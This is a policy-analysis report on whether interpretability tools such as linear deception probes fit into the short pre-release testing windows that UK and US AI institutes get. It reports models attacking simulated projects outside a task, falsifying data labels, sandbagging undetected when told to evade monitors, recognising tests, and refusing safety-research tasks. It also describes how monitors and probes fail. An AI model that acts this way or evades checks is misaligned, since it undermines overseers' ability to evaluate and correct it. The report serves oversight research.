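# Can interpretability methods fit into the time governments get to test AI models before release?

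## What pre-release testing is and what looking inside a model costs

In pre-deployment testing, an outside body examines an AI model before its developer releases it. Two government institutes do this for the most capable ("frontier") models: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The US institute recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), though most documents use the older name. An institute has the model for a limited period, called the pre-deployment testing window, which has often lasted between three working days and a few weeks. Evaluators spend most of it giving the model tasks and judging the results. Interpretability methods provide a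 different kind of evidence because they examine the model's internal computation. Whether an institute can use them before a release depends on how much work they take and how much of that work falls within the window.

### What an institute does with an unreleased model

Pre-release testing depends on voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding them to the existing American arrangements. NIST said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that refusals do not hide what a model can do. The British system is also voluntary, although eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security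 Incidents* reported that the responsible minister had declined to rule out legislation. UK AISI's testing covers cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). techUK (2024) explained in the institute's first months that its evaluations were not meant to label a system "safe" or "unsafe".

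In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) sort outside evaluators' work into four kinds. Capability assessments test whether a model could enable large-scale harm, for instance by automating cyberattacks. Propensity assessments check for deception, sabotage and other behavior nobody requested. In safeguard tests, evaluators try to break the protections, and uplift studies measure how much a model helps a malicious person with a real task.

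OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an example of the procedure, a propensity test that UK AISI ran on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the tools, so Astra could not reach any real system. Evaluators counted the runs in which Astra went outside the challenge and attacked simulated open-source projects. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out using it more explicitly.

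### Why behaviour alone may mislead

Limited coverage is the oldest problem with these tests. As Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, an evaluator can try only a small fraction of the possible prompts, so the result depends on which techniques the evaluator uses. A backdoor, a behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, can go undetected even after a great many ordinary prompts.

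More prompts would improve coverage but do much less about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves differently under test, even a large sample of its behaviour is unrepresentative. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. At one high reasoning setting, 41.1% of samples contained written reasoning about being evaluated, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, 50.6% of Astra's samples did. In the same three days, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo's view, which OpenAI printed in the system card, was that with so much awareness and so little time, the low rates gave no substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

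The effect of awareness on results is less clear than its frequency. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and found signs of awareness in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's. When it excluded every task on which either model had shown such signs, Astra still drew about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. So awareness, or at least the awareness that Astra put into words, does not account for that improvement. In the supply-chain test, awareness may instead have made Astra look more dangerous than it is. Astra often reasoned that the environment might be simulated, sometimes with good grounds. If it attacks only targets that it has correctly identified as fake, the 60 attacks are weak evidence about what it would do to real ones. UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments on this when the system card appeared.

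All of these figures depend on what the model wrote in its chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model produces before its answer. For most evaluators, reading this text has been the closest they get to seeing inside a model, and it is becoming less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's monitorability, the extent to which a monitor can detect misbehaviour, is lower than Sol's. OpenAI attributes this mainly to Astra writing shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so, and being able to do more without writing anything. Astra also has more control over the text. OpenAI gave its models problems along with an arbitrary rule for how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words), Astra followed the rule in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%.

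The most worrying results, however, come from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors. Monitors given the model's actions as well as its reasoning did much better than those given only its reasoning, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a hard task requires inside unrelated text. But actions are little help in detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. A low score looks the same whether the model could not do the task or did not try, and reading the chain of thought was supposed to distinguish the two. When told to, Astra could sandbag without being detected. OpenAI concludes that auditing techniques have to reach beyond the chain of thought, and the system card lists activation monitoring among the alternatives under investigation.

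Future designs may widen the gap. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which sends its intermediate results through the same layers repeatedly so that it can do more computation between written tokens. OpenAI is fairly sure that this did not cause the change in controllability. The safety experts Fortune (2026) spoke to worried more about the precedent, since other companies may take the technique further until nobody can read a model's reasoning steps at all.

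### Activations, layers and three kinds of access

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic using constants set during training, called weights or parameters. The numbers the layers compute along the way are called activations, and they vary with the text while the weights stay the same. From the final activations, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities. Gradients measure how much an output would change if a given weight or activation changed slightly. Activations are worth examining mainly because they can encode information that the model's written reasoning doesn't mention, but evaluators still have to interpret them correctly.

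This report often refers to three methods. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to detect one property, chosen in advance, from a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents those activations using a few features from a large learned dictionary. Circuit tracing maps which features influence which others as the model produces a particular output. How far an evaluator can use any of these methods depends on their access to the model, which Charnock and colleagues divide into the customary three grades.

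| Access | What the evaluator can see or do | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought; perhaps also query earlier checkpoints (saved versions from training) or a version without safety training | Capability tests, jailbreak attempts, monitoring of written reasoning; nothing that reads activations |
| Grey-box | See some internals, such as log-probabilities or selected activations; fine-tune on the evaluator's own data | Better estimates from fewer samples; linear probes and ready-made sparse autoencoders, if the right activations are included |
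| White-box | See and change all activations; use gradients; fine-tune towards an objective of the evaluator's choosing | Circuit tracing, training a new sparse autoencoder, altering activations to see what changes |

The condition in the middle row matters because an agreement that promises "grey-box access" may or may not include the activations needed for a probe. Charnock and colleagues say grey-box access can include activations, but they recommend that developers offer log-probabilities and fine-tuning at the middle level and activations only at the top. Hurel and colleagues, who write about private evaluators, include a partial view of selected activations in the middle level.

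A developer can give evaluators white-box access without handing over the model's weights. It can run their requests through an interface on its own servers, or have them work at its offices. Both arrangements lower the risk of theft but take the developer's staff time to set up.

### Four budgets

An interpretability method needs calendar days, computing, specialist hours and access to the model. Computing is measured in GPU-hours, and one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour. The processors used for a closed model usually belong to the developer, so an institute may have to ask for time on them even if it has plenty of its own hardware. Specialist hours are work by people who can choose a layer, build a control and tell a real finding from an artefact.

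Charnock and colleagues assume constant staffing, so a longer window means more expert hours. That is reasonable for their purpose, but too few days can limit the work even when there are enough expert hours. Five researchers supply twenty-five working days of labour in a five-day window, but they cannot finish a job with six steps that each take a day and must be done in order. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat failed runs, and Charnock and colleagues add that deeper access typically takes longer to use. An institute that gets access to activations for less than a week may therefore gain very little unless its tools are ready at the start.

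### Fixed cost and per-question cost

What "ready" means depends on how a method's cost divides. The fixed cost is what someone must spend once per model before the tool works at all. The per-question cost is what each further question then takes. If the fixed cost is F days, each question takes q days, and the window is W days long, an evaluator working through questions one at a time can answer

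n = (W − F) / q

questions, and none if F is larger than W. If someone has paid the fixed cost before the window opens, F drops out and the number becomes W / q.

Suppose one tool needs twelve days of preparation and then half a day per question, while another needs no preparation but two days per question. In a five-day window, testers could answer no questions with the first tool and two with the second. If the first tool had already been prepared, they could answer ten with it. In a twenty-day window, they could answer sixteen with the first tool even if they had to prepare it during that time. Whether a method takes too long therefore depends on who prepared it and when.

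An institute can do some preparation without the model. Months ahead, it can write test prompts, label examples, debug its software and rehearse on openly available models. But before the testing window opens, ordinarily only the developer can build tools fitted to the model's own weights, such as probes and sparse autoencoders, or let others build them. An institute that relies on a developer's tool then has to check it, which adds back some of the work it had saved. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly during a period of twenty business days before release. A tool built on an early checkpoint may therefore need to be refitted, or at least validated again, on the final one.

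### Two cost rules and an illustrative model

Two rules of thumb are enough to estimate the computing. Running text through a model, known as a forward pass, takes about

2 × parameters × tokens

arithmetic operations, because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition for every token. Training takes about

6 × parameters × tokens.

The extra four come from the backward pass, which computes gradients for the activations and for the weights. Each set of gradients takes about as much compute as a forward pass. For models that use only part of their network for each token, the parameter count should include only the active parameters. For looped models, the estimate should be multiplied by the number of times each token goes through the loop. Both rules omit some of the computation that very long texts require, so they give little more than an order of magnitude.

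All later calculations use the same example model, which has 100 billion active parameters and produces 16,384 numbers, called activations, at each layer for each token. It runs on GPUs that each perform 4 × 10^14 operations per second. These are round figures and don't describe a real system.

For this model, a forward pass takes 2 × 10^11 operations per token. One GPU can therefore process 2,000 tokens a second, or 7.2 million an hour. Processing a million tokens takes one GPU a little over eight minutes. Processing a billion takes about 139 GPU-hours, which 64 GPUs could finish in a little over two hours. Fine-tuning the whole model on ten million tokens takes 6 × 10^18 operations, or about 4.2 GPU-hours.

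Storage grows just as quickly. At two bytes per number, the activations of a single layer take up about 33 kilobytes per token, or 33 gigabytes for a million tokens and 33 terabytes for a billion. An evaluator can avoid storing activations by processing them as the model produces them, provided the tool is already running alongside the model. The estimates cover arithmetic but not memory. At two bytes each, the active parameters alone fill 200 gigabytes, so the model would usually have to be split across several GPUs. The estimates also assume that the model reads text in bulk. Generating text one token at a time uses the processors less efficiently, so an experiment that needs long answers will take more GPU time than the rule predicts.

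## How long UK AISI and US CAISI have had, and with what access and staff

In the best-documented cases, UK AISI and US CAISI had between three and eight days to test a model before its release. The firmest evidence comes from system cards, the technical reports that developers publish with their models, because some include the institutes' own statements. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), UK AISI said that it tested the model for three working days. In the card for the previous model in the series, Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), it said that its testing began on 13 November and lasted eight days.

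Most of the other known lengths come from a list in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack author miclchen. An AI model did the research and miclchen made spot checks and corrections, so the figures need some care. The figures for UK AISI's work on the two Opus models match Anthropic's system cards, but miclchen credits "Stein et al." with a sentence that appears almost word for word in a footnote by Charnock and colleagues. This list is the only source for the table's American entries. For comparison, the table includes three private evaluators: Apollo Research, the biosecurity group SecureBio, and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do without human help.

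| Model and release | Tester | Time before release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | First checkpoint four weeks before release; three weeks of work | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | Access from seven days before release | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | Eight days of testing, from 13 November | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | US CAISI | One week, including at least two to three days of red-teaming | miclchen |
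| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | Three working days | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US CAISI | One week | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | Checkpoints on 24 and 26 January; no formal assessment | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days, 2 to 9 April | miclchen |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | Three days | OpenAI's system card |

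miclchen has no length for either institute after Opus 4.6, but UK AISI went on testing new models. In July 2026 Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the institute had tried the model on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The institute also tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it, as its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair in a letter that ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) quotes. By 12 October it was evaluating Gemini 4 Argon, a new Google model, according to The Indian Express.

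### Days of access and days of work

Testers have less working time than a count of calendar days suggests. UK AISI's access to Sonnet 4.5 began on a Monday and Anthropic launched the model the following Monday, which left five working days for testing, checking and writing up. miclchen quotes Anthropic describing the arrangement as "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround".

It is unclear whether the institute's eight days with Opus 4.5 were calendar days or working days. Counting from Thursday 13 November 2025, eight calendar days would end on 20 November and include six working days, while eight working days would end on 24 November, the day of the release. Calendar days are more likely, since Anthropic had the findings in time to print them in the system card. The same ambiguity may explain why OpenAI put METR's work on o3 and o4-mini at 15 days and METR put it at three weeks,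 since the two figures agree if OpenAI counted working days.

GPT-5, which METR tested, had the longest testing window of the recent models on miclchen's list. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. That gave METR 20 working days before the release, and it spent about 15 of them on the evaluation. miclchen could not establish whether METR's access lasted until the release.

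Interpretability jobs that run unattended can use nights and weekends, while specialists are limited to working days. If a developer lent an institute 64 GPUs for a calendar week, the institute would have 10,752 GPU-hours, enough for the example model described earlier to read about 77 billion tokens. Each specialist would have five working days. In a one-week window, an institute with processors available is therefore more likely to run out of specialists' time than computing, unless the method needs a very large training run. The specialists would also have to start that run early, since they can't check its results until it finishes.

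### What UK AISI found in three days

UK AISI used its three days with Opus 4.6 to test whether the model would sabotage AI safety research while working inside an AI company. It found no sabotage. It also found that Opus 4.6 refused 26% of safety research tasks, compared with 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.4% and 11.0% for the older models.

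Apollo learned much less from its time with the same model. It received its first checkpoint on a Saturday and another on the Monday. Preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model's outputs often mentioned that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. According to the summary it wrote with Anthropic, the result is not evidence for or against the model.

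The two groups may have tested different checkpoints, but their preparation probably mattered too. By the time of the Opus 4.5 test, UK AISI had used Petri, an open-source tool, to build its own software for simulating coding sessions. In trials on harmless tasks, models struggled to distinguish the simulated sessions from real records of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. If the institute used the same software in February, it began its three days with realistic scenarios and results from older models for comparison. Apollo would have had to develop new scenarios after the window opened.

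Even after good preparation, UK AISI acknowledged that Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage extremely rarely, or wait until it was confident of not being caught. More test runs would partly address the first possibility. If 1,000 independent runs contain no sabotage, the true rate in that setting could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Ten times as many runs, also without sabotage, would lower that limit to about 0.03%, but only for the scenarios tested.

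A model that waits for the right moment is a harder problem, and Opus 4.6 was better than its predecessors at recognising tests. Shown a simulated conversation and a real one, it picked out the simulation 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5, 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 50% for guessing. When UK AISI showed it a single simulated interaction, it identified the test 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 talked about being tested less often than the older models did, so counting its remarks could not show how often it had noticed. Anthropic's internal examination, which did look at activations, found high rates of awareness that the model had not put into words.

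### Which version, and how much of it

UK AISI tested early snapshots of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic compared the Opus 4.5 snapshot with the released model and found somewhat fewer unnecessary refusals and somewhat more talk of being evaluated. It saw no significant change in sabotage-related behaviour and expected the institute's tests to give the same result on the released model. For Opus 4.6, UK AISI later confirmed that its conclusions seemed to hold for the final model. Repeating a behavioural test on a new checkpoint is fairly simple because the prompts still work. A probe for evaluation awareness needs more checking, and the Opus 4.5 comparison suggests that the property it is meant to detect can shift in the last days before a release.

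Developers have been fairly willing to share versions with fewer safeguards. Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of Opus 4.5, without the training to refuse harmful requests, for red-teaming and for trials of how much the model helps people with dangerous tasks. Because this work takes longer, Anthropic supplied an earlier snapshot for it. Anthropic's list of these evaluations includes red-teaming by US CAISI, which tested whether the model could produce accurate biological protocols and creative ideas for biological threats. US CAISI therefore presumably worked with the helpful-only version.

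Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic also gave both institutes several versions of their safety classifiers, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, along with details of their architecture, known vulnerabilities and the scores the filters assigned. UK AISI also seems to have had access to Opus 4.5's written reasoning. Its results give separate rates for how often the model mentioned being tested, 17.1% with reasoning switched on and 12.7% with it switched off.

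Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no external evaluator had yet piloted white-box access, which would include activations, on a closed model. They relied on public information and warned that companies may be providing access they haven't described. The institutes' published findings on the Opus models concern only behaviour. The closest precedents for deeper access are from 2023, when OpenAI let some outsiders fine-tune a model on their own data and see the log-probabilities of output tokens. Neither would be enough for a linear probe, which needs the model's activations.

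Some work aims to make deeper access safer. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) mentions that US CAISI partnered in March with OpenMined, a nonprofit, to develop ways of evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential. One candidate is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer where an evaluator's code can run on a developer's data without either side seeing the other's secrets. Charnock and colleagues consider such tools promising but still too slow for very large computations. Enclaves also require everyone to be online at the same time, which is hard to arrange in a three-day test shared between London and San Francisco.

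### Twenty working days

Two recent standards suggest a much longer window. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies may choose to sign, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Charnock and colleagues sometimes treat this as a requirement on signatories, although "appropriate" is weaker than "required". AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, describes at least 20 business days as "often necessary" for assessing substantially novel systems, as quoted by miclchen.

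UK AISI's three days with Opus 4.6 were 15% of a 20-working-day window. Its time with Opus 4.5 was probably 30%, and a one-week American window is 25%. Only METR's access to GPT-5 came close to the full 20 days. In *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz objected that a few days were not enough for outside testers and that Anthropic was now releasing models a month or two apart. At that pace, a 20-working-day window for every model would take up between half and nearly all of the time between releases.

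Charnock and colleagues combine time with two other kinds of access, to the model and to information about it, in three levels:

- **AL1** gives evaluators black-box access, including helpful-only versions and visible reasoning, for at least 20 business days. They also receive basic information such as the system prompt and a list of safety measures. The authors suggest this for minor updates and low-risk models.
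- **AL2** adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and fuller accounts of the developer's own evaluations, again with at least 20 business days. It is meant for significant jumps in capability.
- **AL3** adds activations and gradients, a detailed breakdown of the training data, and the developer's full internal reports. The period is longer than 20 business days. It might suit a model whose release depends on the results.

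The paper links these levels to the EU code's terms "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative". According to the paper, companies could offer AL2 today. It cites "minimal time" in explaining why AL1 provides only basic assurance, yet assigns AL1 the same 20 business days as AL2. On the stricter reading, the institutes had less time than AL1 requires for Sonnet 4.5 and for each of the two Opus models, though they had more than AL1 requires in some kinds of access.

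Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators with one to three weeks to find mainly obvious vulnerabilities, using basic prompting, public benchmarks and other existing tools. That is too pessimistic for UK AISI's work on Opus 4.6, which produced a detailed comparison in three days, but it is consistent with the reason that work went quickly. They also understand that developers prefer short windows because longer ones take up the time of employees who supervise the evaluation and may delay the release.

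UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, estimates how long testing should take. It describes a pilot system of three tiers, in which a worrying result at one tier leads to more intensive work at the next. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. Tests with more manual work take one to two weeks, and the most thorough assessments, with full expert red-teaming and sometimes studies of human users, take several weeks.

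By those estimates, three working days are enough to run the automated tests but not to check and report them at the usual pace. A worrying result at the end of the third day would leave no time for the next tier. The techniques the institute listed at that stage were automated tests, agent tasks, expert red-teaming and human studies, so any time for interpretability would have had to come out of the same schedule. Interpretability could still help the institute decide where to look further. For instance, if a quick examination of activations suggested that a model was underperforming on purpose, red-teamers could investigate that first.

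### Money and staff

US CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to a November 2026 Associated Press story. That implies about $80 million a year for UK AISI. CAISI has also lost staff and has no permanent head. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as CAISI's acting director.

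Two former officials told the Associated Press that the institute's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that findings could be altered or muted as a result, though others think being closer to the president might bring the institute more money. The institute has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why. Without those reports, outsiders are unlikely to learn how long its tests lasted or what methods it used.

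The institute still publishes guidance. In late November it asked for comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), to measuring how much AI helps people carry out dangerous tasks. Its partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and data for AI developers, produced a first benchmark in October. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes it as 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful applications. Scale had run about 30 frontier models on it by the time of the announcement, so US CAISI can immediately run the same questions on a new model and compare the scores. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them.

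An institute can buy this kind of preparation from a contractor long before a testing period begins, but it can't buy interpretability tools fitted to the new model that early. US CAISI can, however, draw on specialists from several government agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, which Edwards says can take part in its evaluations. Their expertise is in AI and national security, which doesn't necessarily include training probes or tracing circuits. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

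UK AISI is better placed. In *Early lessons* it claimed to have one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world, but gave no headcount. It has since run its own experiment on detecting sandbagging, using both methods that read activations and methods that don't. How much those researchers could help before a release depends as much on when testing windows fall as on the size of the team. An institute that tests models from four or five developers may face two overlapping windows at short notice, and a team large enough for only one may have to rely on behavioural tests for the second model.

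### Uncertain access in 2026

During 2026 the institutes also became less certain of getting models at all. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that led to a voluntary framework for testing the most capable American models. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 4 August, in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, that the White House had completed the framework on schedule and that it covers only how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The framework therefore leaves out deception, sabotage and most other questions for which evaluators might want interpretability.

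The White House did not publish the framework, and CBS News reported on 10 September that it was still unavailable to the public. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. But around the start of November the administration declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Researchers therefore can't compare any minimum period of access the framework sets for testers with the 20 business days in the European code.

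British access became uncertain on 1 September, when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI first. ITPro described this as the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic had let American organisations test the model, and de Zoete wrote that the company had said no organisation outside the United States had access. The missed test mattered because Mythos 5.1 and its sister model, Fable 5.1, had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models Anthropic had released, according to the company's September system card.

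Later that month Politico reported, in an article that ITPro summarised, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which also refused to release the framework documents. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A senior American official told Politico that testing by American authorities first had been the policy for every new frontier model. UK AISI's test of Astra could be consistent with that policy if American officials had finished with the model before UK AISI received it.

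If the American review does come first, UK AISI can have less time to test even when nobody refuses it access. Suppose a developer has a model ready two weeks before its release date. If the two institutes start together, each has ten working days, but if one has to wait a week for the other, it has only five. A method that needs at least six working days would then no longer fit. The institutes could save some time by sharing tools. For example, the first to finish might pass on a probe it had already trained, if the developer and both governments agreed.

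On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that UK AISI would be able to test the most powerful models before their release. A Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit described this as the reversal of an American policy. But The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes Narayan as saying he had worked with the American government and developers to "retain" access, and British ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. He named Gemini 4 Argon as one of the models under evaluation. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

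Staged releases may give the institutes more time for testing. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners, and The Tribune reported that UK AISI worked on Argon before Google released the model more widely. If developers let the institutes keep their access between a limited launch and a general one, the institutes could use that period for slower methods. Their findings would come too late to influence the first release but might still affect who gets the model next.

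## Linear probes, which can be trained in hours

A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activations at one layer of a model. Researchers choose the weights so that the sum is high for text with a certain property and low for text without it. An evaluator could use a probe to look for signs of lying, for example, without relying on the model's chain of thought. Alain and Bengio introduced the technique for image classifiers, and in 2023 Azaria and Mitchell used it to predict from a language model's activations whether a statement was true. The computing takes minutes even for a very large model, but making good examples and finding out what a probe has really learned take much longer.

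### From labelled text to a score

An evaluator starts with labelled examples, say 1 for replies in which the model lies and 0 for honest ones. They run each example through the model and record the activations at one layer. The example model has 16,384 of these for every token, and averaging them over the tokens of a reply gives a list of 16,384 numbers, x. The probe turns that list into a probability:

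p = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in x. The product w·x multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The constant b shifts the total up or down, and the sigmoid function converts it into a value between 0 and 1. The usual way to find w and b is logistic regression, which minimises

average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

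where y is the label. The first part is large when the probe is confidently wrong. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly.

The penalty matters because this probe has more weights than examples. With 3,000 examples and 16,384 weights, some choice of w will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even with random labels. A perfect score on the training examples is therefore not evidence that the probe can detect lies. An even simpler method requires no fitting and sets w to the average activations of the lies minus those of the honest replies.

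Next, the evaluator chooses a threshold above which a reply counts as suspicious. They can score a large set of harmless replies and pick the value that only 1% exceed, which sets the false-alarm rate at 1% for text of that kind. Finally, they test the probe on new material, preferably from a different setting. They can measure the detection rate, which is the share of lies that score above the threshold, or AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, a probe with a high AUROC can still be useless at the chosen threshold.

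### Apollo's deception probe

The standard example is a probe from Apollo Research, presented by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (February 2025). They used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) reuses the training design and describes it. Each pair of examples has the same question and the same partial answer, but one system prompt tells the assistant to be honest and the other tells it to be deceptive. The partial answer is a true statement without its last five words, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", so the model could still finish it truthfully or falsely. The probe reads only the answer, because if it also read the system prompt, it might just learn to recognise the word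 "deceptive".

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probe in settings unlike the training pairs. In one, the model concealed insider trading, and in another, it deliberately underperformed in a safety evaluation. A third, called Roleplaying, has 371 scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie, each with an honest and a deceptive answer. Bajwa and Poesio report that the probe's AUROC on Roleplaying is 0.964.

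The original paper reported a detection rate of at least 96% at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at UK AISI in *Did you lie?* and could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The method was supposed to average the token scores within each harmless reply, then set the threshold so that 1% of those replies exceeded it. The code instead pooled the token scores from all the replies and used their 99th percentile as the threshold. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the detection rate fell to 73.2%. Since the correction changed only the threshold, the original threshold must have been too low, with more than 1% of harmless replies exceeding it. The error doesn't affect the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

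The difference is large enough to change how an institute would use the probe. Suppose an institute runs the corrected version on 10,000 transcripts, ten of which contain a lie. The probe would catch about seven of the lies and also flag about 100 honest transcripts. At ten minutes each, one person would need almost 18 hours to read all the flagged transcripts, more than two of the three working days UK AISI had with Opus 4.6. An institute with less time could read the highest-scoring transcripts first.

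### Harder tests

Later results on how well these probes generalise have been less encouraging. Bajwa and Poesio trained deception probes on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 306 true facts. The probes scored close to 1.0 on facts held back from training, but their AUROC on other kinds of deception was at most 0.722. The model's size may explain some of the shortfall. Cooney and colleagues tested two kinds of probe and two other lie detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt told the model to lie, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models.

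Narrow training data is another cause. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that probes with an AUROC above 0.96 on clean tests became fragile when the style of the text changed. Training on several styles brought the average AUROC back to about 0.98 on styles the probes had not seen. But when Cooney and colleagues tried their own more varied training data, the typical result got slightly worse. It may be easier to prepare a probe for a change in style than for a change in why or how the model is lying.

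The most relevant test for a government institute uses lies that come from training, because the evaluator has no prompt that explains them. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female or a habit of doing badly on maths questions in English. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so chance is 0.5. The median for Apollo's probe fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained ones. Its AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe's scores therefore still partly separated lies from honest replies, and part of the problem seems to be the threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary chat. An institute might do better by setting the threshold on honest replies that resemble its own tests, if it can establish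 that they are honest.

Cooney and colleagues also designed a probe that reads the model's activations as it answers yes or no to the follow-up question "Did you lie in the last message?" This probe raised the median on the trained lies to 0.65. A language model that judged the chain of thought did best, at 0.82, but the researchers had selected models whose chain of thought showed the hidden belief. That advantage could disappear with a model like Astra, which often writes little or no reasoning. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. They think a probe could still plausibly serve as one of several auditing tools, where it would only have to point to transcripts worth investigating.

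### Probes in production at Google

Google DeepMind has had more success with a task where examples are easier to label. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training set had 3,175 examples, most of which cybersecurity experts had labelled as attacks. Google drew on their findings for probes it now runs on public versions of Gemini.

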